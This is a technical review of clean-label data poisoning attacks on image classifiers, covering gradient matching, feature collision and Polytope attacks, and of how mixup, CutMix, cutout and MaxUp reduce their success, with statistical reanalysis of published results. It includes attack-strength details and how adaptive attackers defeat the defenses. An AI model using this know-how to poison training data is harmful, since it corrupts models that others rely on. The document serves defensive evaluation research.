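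In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet with perturbations bounded by 8/255 and succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. That 0.05% was about half of one class, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and all the poisons came from the same one. Xu and colleagues tested smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 with dogs as targets. Among the dogs that clean networks classify most reliably, gradient matching succeeded 96% of the time with 500 poisons, 59% with 125 and 26% with 50. Among the least reliably classified dogs, it still succeeded 66% of the time with 50 poisons.

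### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues combined several of these changes in a benchmark that gives every attack the same targets, images to poison and perturbation bound (8/255). The attacker receives one trained ResNet-18. In the transfer tests, the extractor is pretrained on CIFAR-100, and 25 of the 2,500 training images are poisons. A "white-box" victim uses the attacker's extractor, and "black-box" victims use MobileNetV2 or VGG11, an older design without ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. In the from-scratch tests, the victim trains for 200 epochs on all 50,000 images, 500 of which are poisons. All victims use flips, crops and gradient descent with momentum.

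| Attack | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, MobileNetV2 | From scratch, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 45% | 25% | 8% |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths when the victim used a different feature extractor. Clean networks in this setup were 75–80% accurate, so they would assign a random target to a randomly chosen wrong class about 2–3% of the time, and some of the black-box successes may be ordinary mistakes. Only gradient matching seriously threatened victims who trained from scratch, and it also weakened as the victim's network differed more from the attacker's.

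VGG11's low success rate does not show that the architecture resists poisoning. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, they made the poisons on two copies of each of the three architectures, and success against VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on VGG-13, a slightly deeper relative, with an attacker who knew the architecture. It succeeded every time on the targets that clean networks classify least reliably, but only 9–22% of the time on those they classify most reliably.

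The benchmark paper reports inconsistent success rates for the same attacks. In the white-box transfer test, its main table and its dataset-size experiment give 22% for feature collision and 33% for Convex Polytope, while its appendix gives 16% and 24%. Their black-box rates are also lower in the appendix, at 3.5% and 4.5%. Two separate runs of 100 trials could easily differ this much, and the attacks rank in the same order in both versions. Convex Polytope succeeds 88% of the time in the baseline but 100% in the dataset-size experiment, in what appears to be the same setup with five poisons and 500 images. Gradient matching's success rate against MobileNetV2 is 25% in Schwarzschild and colleagues' paper and 36% in *Witches' Brew*, although both papers use the same benchmark and report identical rates for ResNet-18 and VGG11.

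The ranking of the attacks also depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a VGG16 trained from scratch, and gradient matching 32%. These rates come from only 25 trials, with a standard error of about 10 points, so they don't establish that Bullseye Polytope is the stronger attack there. They do show that it can work against a network trained from scratch, although it almost always failed to on CIFAR-10. *Witches' Brew* reports a similar result with a bound of 32/255 and a six-layer network trained from scratch, where the Bullseye objective succeeded 79% of the time and the feature-collision objective 53%.

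One test in *Witches' Brew* came closer to attacking a real victim whose model is unknown. Geiping and colleagues prepared poisons on a ResNet-18, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32/255, then uploaded the poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its architecture or training procedure. They tested one target over five training runs. The attack succeeded by the usual measure in one run, where the poison class was the model's top prediction for the target, but the poison class was among the top five predictions in every run.

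### How strong is gradient matching without a defense?

Gradient matching is the attack that matters most for defenses in the from-scratch setting, but its reported success rate varies between papers. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained their victim models for 80 epochs instead of the 40 used by Geiping and colleagues. They explain that test accuracy was only 92.01% after 40 epochs, compared with 93.50% after 80, and that they wanted to show their defense working in more realistic training. All rates below are for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with flips and crops, under a poison budget of 1%.

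| Experiment | Perturbation bound | Epochs | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, *Witches' Brew* | 16/255 | 40 | 10 targets, 8 victims each | 90% |
| Geiping and colleagues, *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* | 16/255 | 40 | 20 | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | 16/255 | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8/255 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 8/255 | 200 | 100 | 45% |

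The difference between 90% and 45% is much too large to be chance. Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 16 and the victim trains briefly than when the limit is 8 and the victim trains for a long time. The table cannot separate the effect of the limit from that of training length, because both change between the first row and the last.

The intermediate differences are less certain than they look. At 16/255, doubling the epochs is associated with a drop from 90% to 75%, but with 20 trials per setting, the standard error of that difference is about 12 points. Liu and colleagues' comparison of the two bounds keeps the number of epochs fixed and is the cleanest in the table, but its 25-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points if the two sets of trials are treated as independent. The rates of 50% and 45% are indistinguishable, although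 one victim trained two and a half times as long as the other.

Han and colleagues' attack success rate without a defense was 75% at 8/255, well above the other two rates at that bound, which further complicates the comparison. MetaPoison's success rate also varies between studies. Against ResNet-18 victims trained without augmentation, at a bound of 8/255, it was 69.5% in Geiping and colleagues' experiments and 45% in Liu and colleagues'.

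The papers also reduced the learning rate at different points in training, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used less than half the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used in *Witches' Brew*. Their attacker used only one random start, whereas the attacker in *Witches' Brew* kept the best of eight. Each group also drew its own targets, and the choice of target can change the result a great deal.

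Longer training could plausibly weaken the attack, because the gradients have to stay aligned for more steps. It also produces a more accurate network, which may classify the target correctly by a wider margin. One could test this by training victim networks on the same poisons for 40, 80 and 200 epochs, keeping everything else fixed.

### Newer reruns and other networks

Recent reruns also report different success rates. Xu and colleagues built on Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark code but trained for 40 epochs. Their average of about 79% for planes is much closer to the rate in *Witches' Brew* than to the benchmark's 45%. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that gradient matching succeeded in only 35 of 100 tests on CIFAR-10.

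Xu and colleagues' transfer results agree better with the benchmark. Feature collision succeeded on 1% of the most reliably classified targets and 28% of the least reliably classified ones. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% and 95%, respectively. For both attacks, the benchmark's rate for randomly chosen targets falls between these two figures.

On TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues tried gradient matching on a selection of targets from one class, against VGG-16 victims trained for 40 epochs. The attack succeeded about two-thirds of the time with a budget of 0.05%. The benchmark's attack succeeded 32% of the time with a budget of 0.25%, against victims trained for 200 epochs, so budget alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

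These experiments all use convolutional networks, which process an image through small filters that slide across it. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) found that poisoning could harm vision transformers too, but far less successfully and only when the attacker contaminated more of the data. Its attack, which constructs data that imitate a malicious gradient, differs from gradient matching, so the result is weak evidence of how well the poisons in *Witches' Brew* would work against a transformer.

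Attackers have also tried to make poisons less dependent on the details of training. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) describes how the same poisoned dataset can lead to many different trained networks, depending on the training algorithm, the starting weights and the architecture. Its method searches nearby weights for the set at which the poisons work worst, then improves the poisons there. The search stays within one architecture, so it does not directly prepare the poisons for a victim who uses another.

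### What this means for measuring a defense

Because these attacks are so fragile, Geiping and colleagues used stronger versions of them to test defenses in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. Earlier papers had tried to show how small a change to the data could still do serious harm. An attack that barely works is a poor test of a defense, because almost any defense will break it.

Geiping and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their own defense, which creates new poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them. It worked extremely well against attackers who did not know about it. The researchers did not count this as strong evidence, because they expected most changes to the training procedure, including added augmentation, a new learning rate or different optimizer settings, to have the same effect. In their main test, the attacker retrained the substitute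 network with exactly the same defense and settings as the victim before making the poisons.

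## What do mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp do to a poisoned training set?

Mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp don't change the stored training set, so the 500 poisoned bird images stay in it with their labels. But each time a poisoned image comes up in a batch, the victim's program blends it with another image, pastes part of another image over it or blanks part of it out. The program makes new random choices in every epoch, so the network rarely trains on the exact image that the attacker prepared.

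### Why practitioners already use them

A large network can memorize its training images instead of learning what the classes have in common. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) showed this by replacing 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. With ordinary training, the network eventually fit nearly all the wrong labels and finished with a test error of 16.6%. With a strong form of mixup, the final error was 6.4%. This result does not directly apply to clean-label poisons, because their labels are correct, but it explains mixup's appeal.

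Cutout, CutMix and MaxUp also improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all the labels are correct, according to the papers that introduced them, *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017), *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) and *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020).

| Method | Network | Epochs | Test error without it | Test error with it |
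|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | PreAct ResNet-18 | 200 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Cutout | ResNet-18 | 200 | 4.72% | 3.99% |
| CutMix | PyramidNet-200 | 300 | 3.85% | 2.88% |
| MaxUp applied to cutout | ResNet-110 | 200 | 5.16% (cutout alone) | 4.59% |

The rows use different networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Yun and colleagues also tried mixup and cutout on the PyramidNet, with errors of 3.09% and 3.10%.

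### Mixup

Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the images and $y_i$ and $y_j$ their labels, the new training example is

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here each label is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For each batch, the program

1. shuffles a copy of the batch, which gives every image a partner;
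2. draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1;
3. averages each image with its partner, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels with the same weights;
4. takes an ordinary gradient step on the results.

Suppose an attacker raises one pixel value in a bird image from 100 to 116, and mixup combines that image in equal parts with a ship image whose value at the same pixel is 200. The mixed value is 158, compared with 150 without the attack, so mixing halves the attacker's change from 16 to 8. The label becomes half "bird" and half "ship".

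For the usual classification loss, training on such a label is the same as training on both labels at once, each with its own weight:

$$\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y;\theta)=\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x,y_i;\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde x,y_j;\theta)$$

Mixing the labels as well as the images improves accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the images but kept only the label of the image with the larger weight, test error was 5.17%, compared with 4.24% for full mixup and 5.53% for ordinary training.

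The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. With $\alpha=1$, the setting Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes values near 0 and 1 more common, so most mixtures look almost like one of the two originals. A very large $\alpha$ gives weights close to one half.

Mixup extends to any number of images. With mixture width $k$, the example becomes

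$$\tilde x=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \tilde y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1$$

The random weights now come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights. When all its parameters are 1, every combination of weights that adds up to one is equally likely. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that mixing three or more images added computation without further improving accuracy. Practitioners would therefore not already be using four-way mixup, and a defender who adopts it does so for security.

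### Counting the poisons after mixing

Each image mixed with a poisoned bird image comes from the other 49,999 training images, of which 49,500 are clean, so it is clean 99% of the time. If the weights are equal and the other images are clean, a perturbation of at most 16/255 shrinks to at most 8/255 in a two-way mixture and 4/255 in a four-way mixture.

But more training examples now contain some poison. Each image in a mixture is clean with probability 0.99, so the share of mixtures with at least one poison is $1-0.99^2$, or 1.99%, for two images and $1-0.99^4$, or 3.94%, for four. The table gives the numbers for one epoch of 50,000 examples. Its last column assumes weights drawn uniformly at random, as described above.

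| Mixture width | Examples containing a poison | Largest perturbation, equal weights | Chance that a poison keeps over 90% of the weight, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mixing) | 500 | 16/255 | 100% |
| 2 | 995 | 8/255 | 10% |
| 4 | 1,970 | 4/255 | 0.1% |

Without mixing, an average batch of 128 images contains 1.3 poisons. With two-way mixup, an average of 2.5 of the 128 mixtures contain some poison, and with four-way mixup, 5 do. Mixing spreads the poison more thinly without removing any of it. In two-way mixup, each poison enters two mixtures per epoch with an average weight of one half in each, so its total weight still averages one whole image.

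Random weights protect less evenly than equal ones. With two images and a uniform $\lambda$, a poison has more than 90% of the weight in a tenth of its mixtures, where a pixel change of 16/255 stays above 14.4/255. That leaves about 100 nearly intact poisons per epoch, compared with 500 fully intact ones in ordinary training. With four images, the chance that a particular weight exceeds 0.9 is $(1-0.9)^3$, or one in a thousand, which leaves about two nearly intact poisons per epoch. Mixing four images instead of two therefore removes almost all the nearly intact poisons, although it only halves the average weight.

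The short program that Zhang and colleagues published draws one $\lambda$ for each batch. In a fifth of the steps, or about 3,100 of the 15,600 in a 40-epoch run, $\lambda$ is above 0.9 or below 0.1, so every image in the batch is nearly intact in one of its two mixtures. Shuffling also pairs an image with itself about once in 128 times, which leaves the image unchanged.

A smaller $\alpha$ makes near-copies more common. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha=0.2$ for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With this setting, a poison would keep more than 90% of the weight about a third of the time. A victim using mixup this way would still often train on examples very close to the original poisons.

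### CutMix

CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills it with the same region of another. In the notation of Yun and colleagues,

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

where the mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each batch, the program

1. shuffles a copy of the batch to find partners, as in mixup;
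2. draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1;
3. picks a random center and places a box there whose sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the sides of the image;
4. cuts off any part of the box that lies outside the image;
5. pastes the partner's pixels into what remains of the box;
6. resets $\lambda$ to the share of the image that the box left uncovered, and mixes the labels with this corrected value.

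Each pixel in the result comes entirely from one image or the other, so in the earlier example the value would be either 116 or 200, not 158. The part of a poison that survives keeps its full perturbation of up to 16/255, but it covers less of the image than the whole poison did.

How much area does it lose? A uniform $\lambda$ suggests half on average, but cutting the box off at the border makes the pasted share smaller. Measure lengths as fractions of the image's side, and write $s=\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ for the side of the box. Along one axis the box's center $c$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the box sticks out past the near edge by $s/2-c$ whenever $c$ is less than $s/2$. The average length lost at that edge is

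$$\int_0^{s/2}\Big(\frac s2-c\Big)\,dc=\frac{s^2}{8}$$

The opposite edge costs as much again, so an average length of $s-s^2/4$ stays inside the image. The program chooses the horizontal and vertical positions independently, so for a given $s$ the average pasted area is the square of this length:

$$\Big(s-\frac{s^2}{4}\Big)^2=s^2-\frac{s^3}{2}+\frac{s^4}{16}$$

Since $\lambda$ is uniform, so is $s^2$. The averages of $s^2$, $s^3$ and $s^4$ are then 1/2, 2/5 and 1/3, and the average pasted share is

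$$\frac12-\frac15+\frac1{48}=\frac{77}{240}\approx 0.32$$

On average, a poison that receives a CutMix patch thus keeps 68% of its area, and one that supplies the patch makes up 32% of the new image. Each poison does both once per epoch. By the same geometry, the chance that the poison makes up more than 90% of the new image is about 13% when it receives the patch and about 0.1% when it supplies it. As in mixup, about 2% of the training examples contain some poison.

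The correction in step 6 can be large. A 16-by-16 box covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image when it fits inside, but only a sixteenth when it is centered on a corner. Without the correction, a poisoned bird image with a sixteenth of its area covered by a ship would be labeled a quarter "ship". According to a comment in MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.cutmix.cutmix*, the corrected $\lambda$ no longer follows the distribution that the original value was drawn from. The Keras tutorial *CutMix data augmentation for image classification* includes the same correction.

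### Cutout

Cutout blanks out part of an image and puts nothing in its place:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x,\qquad \tilde y=y$$

DeVries and Taylor use a square of fixed size, 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, and center it on a random pixel of the image. They let the square extend past the border, which they found critical to good accuracy, perhaps because the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible. The part inside the image measures 14 by 14 pixels on average, which is 19% of the image, while the whole square would cover 25%.

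Borgnia and colleagues define cutout differently, using the same randomly sized box as in CutMix. If they also clip the box at the image border, their version blanks out 32% of an image on average, considerably more than the original cutout does.

Cutout never combines two images, so the number of poisoned examples stays at 500 per epoch. The perturbation keeps its full strength outside the blank area, and the label is still entirely "bird", even if the blank area covers most of the bird.

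Mixup and CutMix usually change the label too. About 90% of a poison's partners come from the nine classes other than "bird", and mixing with them takes some of the label's weight away from "bird". About one partner in ten is a plane, the target's true class, so the network trains on an image that carries part of the attacker's perturbation and a label that is partly "plane". The roughly 10% of partners that are birds change the image but leave the label entirely "bird".

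### MaxUp

MaxUp is a rule for choosing among augmented copies, and it works with any augmentation. The program makes $m$ random copies $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le m}\ell(x'_i,y;\theta)\Big]$$

For each image in a batch, the program

1. makes $m$ copies with different random augmentations;
2. runs all of them through the network and computes their losses;
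3. keeps the copy with the highest loss and computes a gradient for that copy only.

If four cutout copies of a poisoned bird image have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4, ordinary augmentation with all four would minimize their average, 0.6. MaxUp trains only on the copy with the loss of 1.4. This is the copy the network is currently worst at classifying as a bird, which need not be the one with the least perturbation left. MaxUp with cutout still trains on 500 poisoned examples per epoch, with their labels unchanged. With CutMix, as in the ImageNet experiments of Gong and colleagues, the copies would have mixed labels.

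The version of MaxUp used against poisons chooses among cutout copies, so it doesn't mix images. The formulas in the original MaxUp paper and in Borgnia and colleagues' paper both select the copy with the highest loss. *DP-InstaHide* is misleading about this version when it counts MaxUp among the "mixing" augmentations and describes it as choosing the copy with the lowest loss.

Gong and colleagues describe the extra computation as slight, because only one copy needs a gradient. Computing a gradient usually takes about twice as long as running an image through the network, so with four copies each training step takes roughly twice as much computation as usual. For networks trained from scratch, they use standard augmentation for the first five epochs and then switch to MaxUp. During those five epochs, the poisons are only flipped and cropped.

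### The choices an implementer makes

Each method has several settings that its name doesn't specify, and some of them determine how often an intact poison reaches the network. The poisoning experiments in this table come from Borgnia and colleagues and from *DP-InstaHide*, an extended version of the same work.

| Choice | Original papers and code | Poisoning experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture width $k$ | 2 | 2 and 4 |
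| Mixup weights | Uniform on CIFAR-10; $\alpha$ of 0.2 or 0.4 on ImageNet | Uniform in one paper, equal in the other |
| Probability of applying CutMix | 0.5 on CIFAR-100, 1 on ImageNet | Below 1, value not given |
| Cutout box | 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 | Random size in one paper, original method in the other |
| MaxUp copies | 4 or 10 for image classifiers | 4 cutouts |
| Start of MaxUp | After 5 epochs | After 5 epochs |
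| Epochs on CIFAR-10 | 200 or 300 | 40 |

The CutMix probabilities come from Yun, Han and colleagues' *Official Pytorch implementation of CutMix regularizer* (2019). At a probability of 0.5, half of all batches skip CutMix, so in an average epoch about 250 of the 500 poisons would reach the network with only flips and crops. *DP-InstaHide* mentions that its program switched CutMix on at random, but not how often. A weak result for CutMix could therefore be partly due to the batches that skipped it.

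The mixup weights are also uncertain. Borgnia and colleagues describe random weights, while *DP-InstaHide* uses only equal weights to simplify its theory. Yet the two papers report the same success rates, apart from rounding, for two-way and four-way mixup against gradient matching, so they probably describe the same training runs. Random weights would have left about one poison in five nearly intact in each epoch of two-way mixup, whereas equal weights would have left almost none.

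The poisoning experiments used training settings that suited ordinary training better than mixing. Yun and colleagues found that mixup, cutout and CutMix need more epochs than usual to converge, but the victim models trained for only 40, with a weight decay of 0.0005. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered the test error of ordinary training from 5.53% to 5.18% but raised mixup's from 4.24% to 4.68%. These settings may therefore explain part of the lower accuracy that mixing appears to cause in the poisoning experiments.

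## How far do mixing and heavy augmentation cut poison success?

In the main experiment, two-way mixup cut the success of gradient matching from 90% to 45%, and four-way mixup cut it to 5%. When the attacker prepared for the defense, success rose to about 73% against two-way mixup and 55% against four-way mixup. These figures come from Borgnia and colleagues and from *DP-InstaHide*, a paper by largely the same researchers. Each rate rests on about 20 trials, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

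### Gradient matching on CIFAR-10

Borgnia and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16/255. The appendix to *DP-InstaHide* gives the remaining settings. The networks trained for 40 epochs in batches of 128, using gradient descent with momentum 0.9. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 14, 24 and 35. All the networks, including the control, trained with flips and crops.

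In the table, "unprepared" attackers made their poisons on an ordinary clean network, while "adaptive" attackers first trained that network with the victim's augmentation. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only (control) | 92.08% | 90% (68–99%) | 90% (68–99%) |
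| Two-way mixup | 91.50% | 45% (23–68%) | 73% (39–94%) |
| Four-way mixup | 87.45% | 5% (0–25%) | 55% (32–77%) |
| CutMix | 91.62% | 75% (51–91%) | 60% (36–81%) |
| Cutout | 91.64% | 60% (36–81%) | 81% (54–96%) |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 86.05% | 5% (0–26%) | 20% (6–44%) |

Four-way mixup and MaxUp almost stopped the unprepared attacker, who succeeded once against each. Both successes may be ordinary mistakes. A network with 87.45% accuracy misclassifies about one test image in eight. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns a random target to the poison class 1.4% of the time without any poisoning, so the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 trials is about one in four.

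CutMix did much less, although it changes the training images drastically. Some of its weakness may come from the batches that skipped it.

### What 20 trials can establish

For $x$ successes in $n$ trials, the ends of an exact 95% interval, $p_L$ and $p_U$, solve

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom ni p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom ni p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

If the true rate were below $p_L$, a result as high as $x$ would be surprising, and if it were above $p_U$, a result as low as $x$ would be. For two-way mixup, where 9 of 20 attacks succeeded, the interval runs from 23% to 68%, so the data are compatible with a defense that stops anywhere from about a third to about three quarters of attacks.

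To ask whether mixup did anything at all, compare its 9 successes with the control's 18. Together the two groups had 27 successes in 40 trials. If mixup made no difference, those 27 would have fallen between the groups by chance, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9, in either direction, would be

$$2\cdot\frac{\binom{27}{18}\binom{13}{2}+\binom{27}{19}\binom{13}{1}+\binom{27}{20}\binom{13}{0}}{\binom{40}{20}}\approx 0.006$$

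This is Fisher's exact test. Applied to every defense in the table, it gives these probabilities of a difference from the control at least as unlikely as the one observed:

| Augmentation | Unprepared attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way mixup | 0.6% | 32% |
| Four-way mixup | Below 0.001% | 3% |
| CutMix | 41% | 6% |
| Cutout | 6% | 64% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | Below 0.001% | 0.002% |

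With ten comparisons, at least one p-value will often fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. A cautious reader would divide the threshold by ten, to 0.5%. Four-way mixup meets this stricter threshold against the unprepared attacker, and MaxUp meets it against both attackers. Two-way mixup narrowly misses it, but that doesn't show it has no effect. The results for CutMix and cutout do not show that either helps against gradient matching.

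The ranking of the defenses is even less certain. Borgnia and colleagues call mixup the best of the augmentations that preserve accuracy, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between mixup and CutMix about 11% of the time, and as large as the one between mixup and cutout 53% of the time. Cutout never combines two images, so if mixup did no better than cutout, any strong, unexpected change to the training images might produce much of mixup's effect. Mixing four images instead of two made a clearer difference, which chance alone would produce only 0.8% of the time.

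These tests treat the trials for each defense as separate random draws. If the researchers reused the same 20 targets for every defense, comparing the results target by target would usually detect smaller effects, but neither paper gives results for individual trials.

*DP-InstaHide* lists 72.73% for adaptive attacks on two-way mixup, 81.25% for adaptive attacks on cutout and 5.26% for unprepared attacks on MaxUp, all under a heading of 20 trials, but 20 trials can only give multiples of 5%. The simplest matching fractions are 8 out of 11, 13 out of 16 and 1 out of 19, so perhaps some runs crashed or had not finished. The workshop version of *DP-InstaHide* has the same percentages, while Borgnia and colleagues give 72% for mixup and 5% for MaxUp.

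The tables above use the smaller counts. The choice matters most for two-way mixup, since 11 trials give an interval from 39% to 94%. If the true adaptive rate were 73%, an experimenter would need about 80 trials with mixup and 80 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 90%.

**Which targets does mixup protect?** A 45% poison success rate with mixup could mean that mixup protects every target about half the time, or that it always protects some targets and never protects others. Borgnia and colleagues trained only one network per target, so their results fit either case. The second is plausible because some targets are easier to attack than others. Xu and colleagues found that, without a defense, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the plane images that clean networks classify most reliably and 94% of the time on those they classify least reliably. If mixup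 mainly protected the reliably classified planes, it would help least on the targets that are most vulnerable without it.

### When the attacker expects the defense

An adaptive attacker, who prepares the poisons on a network trained with the victim's augmentation, undid much of the protection. Against four-way mixup, adapting raised the attack's success from 5% to 55%, and a rise that large would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. Four-way mixup thus lowered success by only 35 percentage points, compared with 85 for the non-adaptive attacker. For two-way mixup, the reduction shrank from 45 points to 17, although the rise in success from 45% to 73% could be chance. MaxUp kept most of its effect, and the adaptive attacker succeeded 20% of the time against it. Borgnia and colleagues write that MaxUp reduced poison success by up to 60%, but their table shows drops of 85 points for the non-adaptive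 attacker and 70 for the adaptive one.

CutMix appears to reverse the pattern, because the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one, 60% compared with 75%. The gap is well within noise. Even if it were real, it would not help the victim, because an attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the ordinary poisons. A defender should therefore assume the higher of the two measured rates for each defense:

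- 81% for cutout
- 75% for CutMix
- 73% for two-way mixup
- 55% for four-way mixup
- 20% for MaxUp

Taking the higher of two noisy numbers slightly exaggerates the danger, but it is the right way to compare defenses that attackers know about. On this measure, CutMix has no advantage over mixup. Borgnia and colleagues conclude that CutMix works better against adaptive attackers, and suggest this is because the attacker cannot predict where the pasted patch will fall, but the data do not establish that it works better.

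### Is there an accuracy tradeoff?

Two-way mixup, CutMix and cutout reduced accuracy only slightly, but four-way mixup and MaxUp reduced it much more. The control network misclassified 792 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and networks trained with the first three augmentations misclassified between 836 and 850. The network trained with four-way mixup misclassified 1,255 and the one trained with MaxUp 1,395, which are 58% and 76% more than the control. Borgnia and colleagues put "without an accuracy tradeoff" in their title and write that the augmentations "lose almost no validation accuracy", which is fair only for the first three.

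The two defenses that clearly stopped the unprepared attacker are therefore the two that reduce accuracy the most. A victim who adopted four-way mixup to protect one plane image would misclassify about 460 more test images. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge in the same discussion that mixing four images hurts accuracy, and in *DP-InstaHide* they no longer deny a tradeoff but call it small.

Part of the claim in the paper's title rests on a different attack. The nine-point accuracy gain from CutMix highlighted in the abstract comes from a backdoor experiment in which the attacker put a trigger patch on every training image of one class. The patches had lowered accuracy to 85%, because the network could recognize the class by its patch, and CutMix raised it to 94%. Targeted poisons don't lower overall accuracy in this way, so CutMix has no lost accuracy to restore.

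The short training may account for part of this drop in accuracy. Longer training could recover some of it but could also change how well the poisons work, so an experimenter would have to measure accuracy and poison success again.

### ImageNet

*DP-InstaHide* repeats part of the experiment on ImageNet, with ten trials per setting and no adaptive attack. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials without mixing (95% interval 56–100%), 50% with two-way mixup (19–81%) and 30% with four-way mixup (7–65%). By the same test as before, if mixing had no effect, a difference at least as large as the drop to 30% would have a 2% probability, and one at least as large as the drop to 50% would have a 14% probability.

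The ImageNet result points in the same direction as the CIFAR-10 result, which is some evidence that the effect is not limited to small images. The researchers did not report clean accuracy, so the effect of four-way mixup on ImageNet accuracy is unknown. They give the poison budget as 0.01% of the training set, roughly a tenth of one class, and describe this as the original setting, but the best-known ImageNet result in *Witches' Brew* used 0.05%. Either the attack was remarkably strong for its budget or one of the figures is wrong.

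### Feature collision and Convex Polytope

Mixing had its most striking effect on feature collision, where both mixup and CutMix cut the success rate from 80% to 5% in 20 trials. It reduced Convex Polytope's success less, from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. If mixing had no effect, the chance of drops at least as large as those for feature collision would be a few in a million by Fisher's test. The corresponding chances for Convex Polytope are 9% for mixup and 0.3% for CutMix, so only CutMix's effect on that attack is convincing.

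But what were the poisons' victims? According to the appendix to *DP-InstaHide*, the researchers used the framework of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with the settings proposed there and the benchmark's constraints. The undefended success rates do not fit that description:

| Experiment | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| *DP-InstaHide*, no defense | 80% | 95% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, benchmark with a known extractor | 22% | 33% |
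| Schwarzschild and colleagues, original setups re-created | 92% | 88% |
| The same, with standard augmentation and normalization in pretraining (Adam) | 42% | 37% |
| The same, with gradient descent and momentum | 51% | 12% |
| *DP-InstaHide*, mixup | 5% | 70% |
| *DP-InstaHide*, CutMix | 5% | 50% |

The gap from the benchmark is too large to be due to chance. If feature collision's true success rate were 22%, 16 or more successes in 20 trials would occur in fewer than one in ten million experiments. The corresponding result for Convex Polytope would be even less likely.

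The re-created original setups fit much better than the benchmark. With 20 trials, an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate of 92%, and an observed 95% with a true rate of 88%. Two backdoor attacks in *DP-InstaHide* show the same pattern. They succeeded 60% and 65% of the time without a defense, while Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 69% and 86% in the original setups and 10% and 5% in the benchmark.

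However, the original setups do not settle the matter. Under the benchmark's perturbation bound of 8/255, the re-created feature-collision attack succeeded only 7% of the time. The researchers may have kept the original setups' looser limits, but the description leaves the network, the bound and the number of poisons unclear. It is also unclear whether they applied mixing when pretraining the feature extractor or only when training on the poisoned data.

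The benchmark already trains its victim models with flips and crops, but the original setups for these two attacks do not. If the researchers used the original setups, the measured drop in poison success includes any protection that flips and crops alone would have given.

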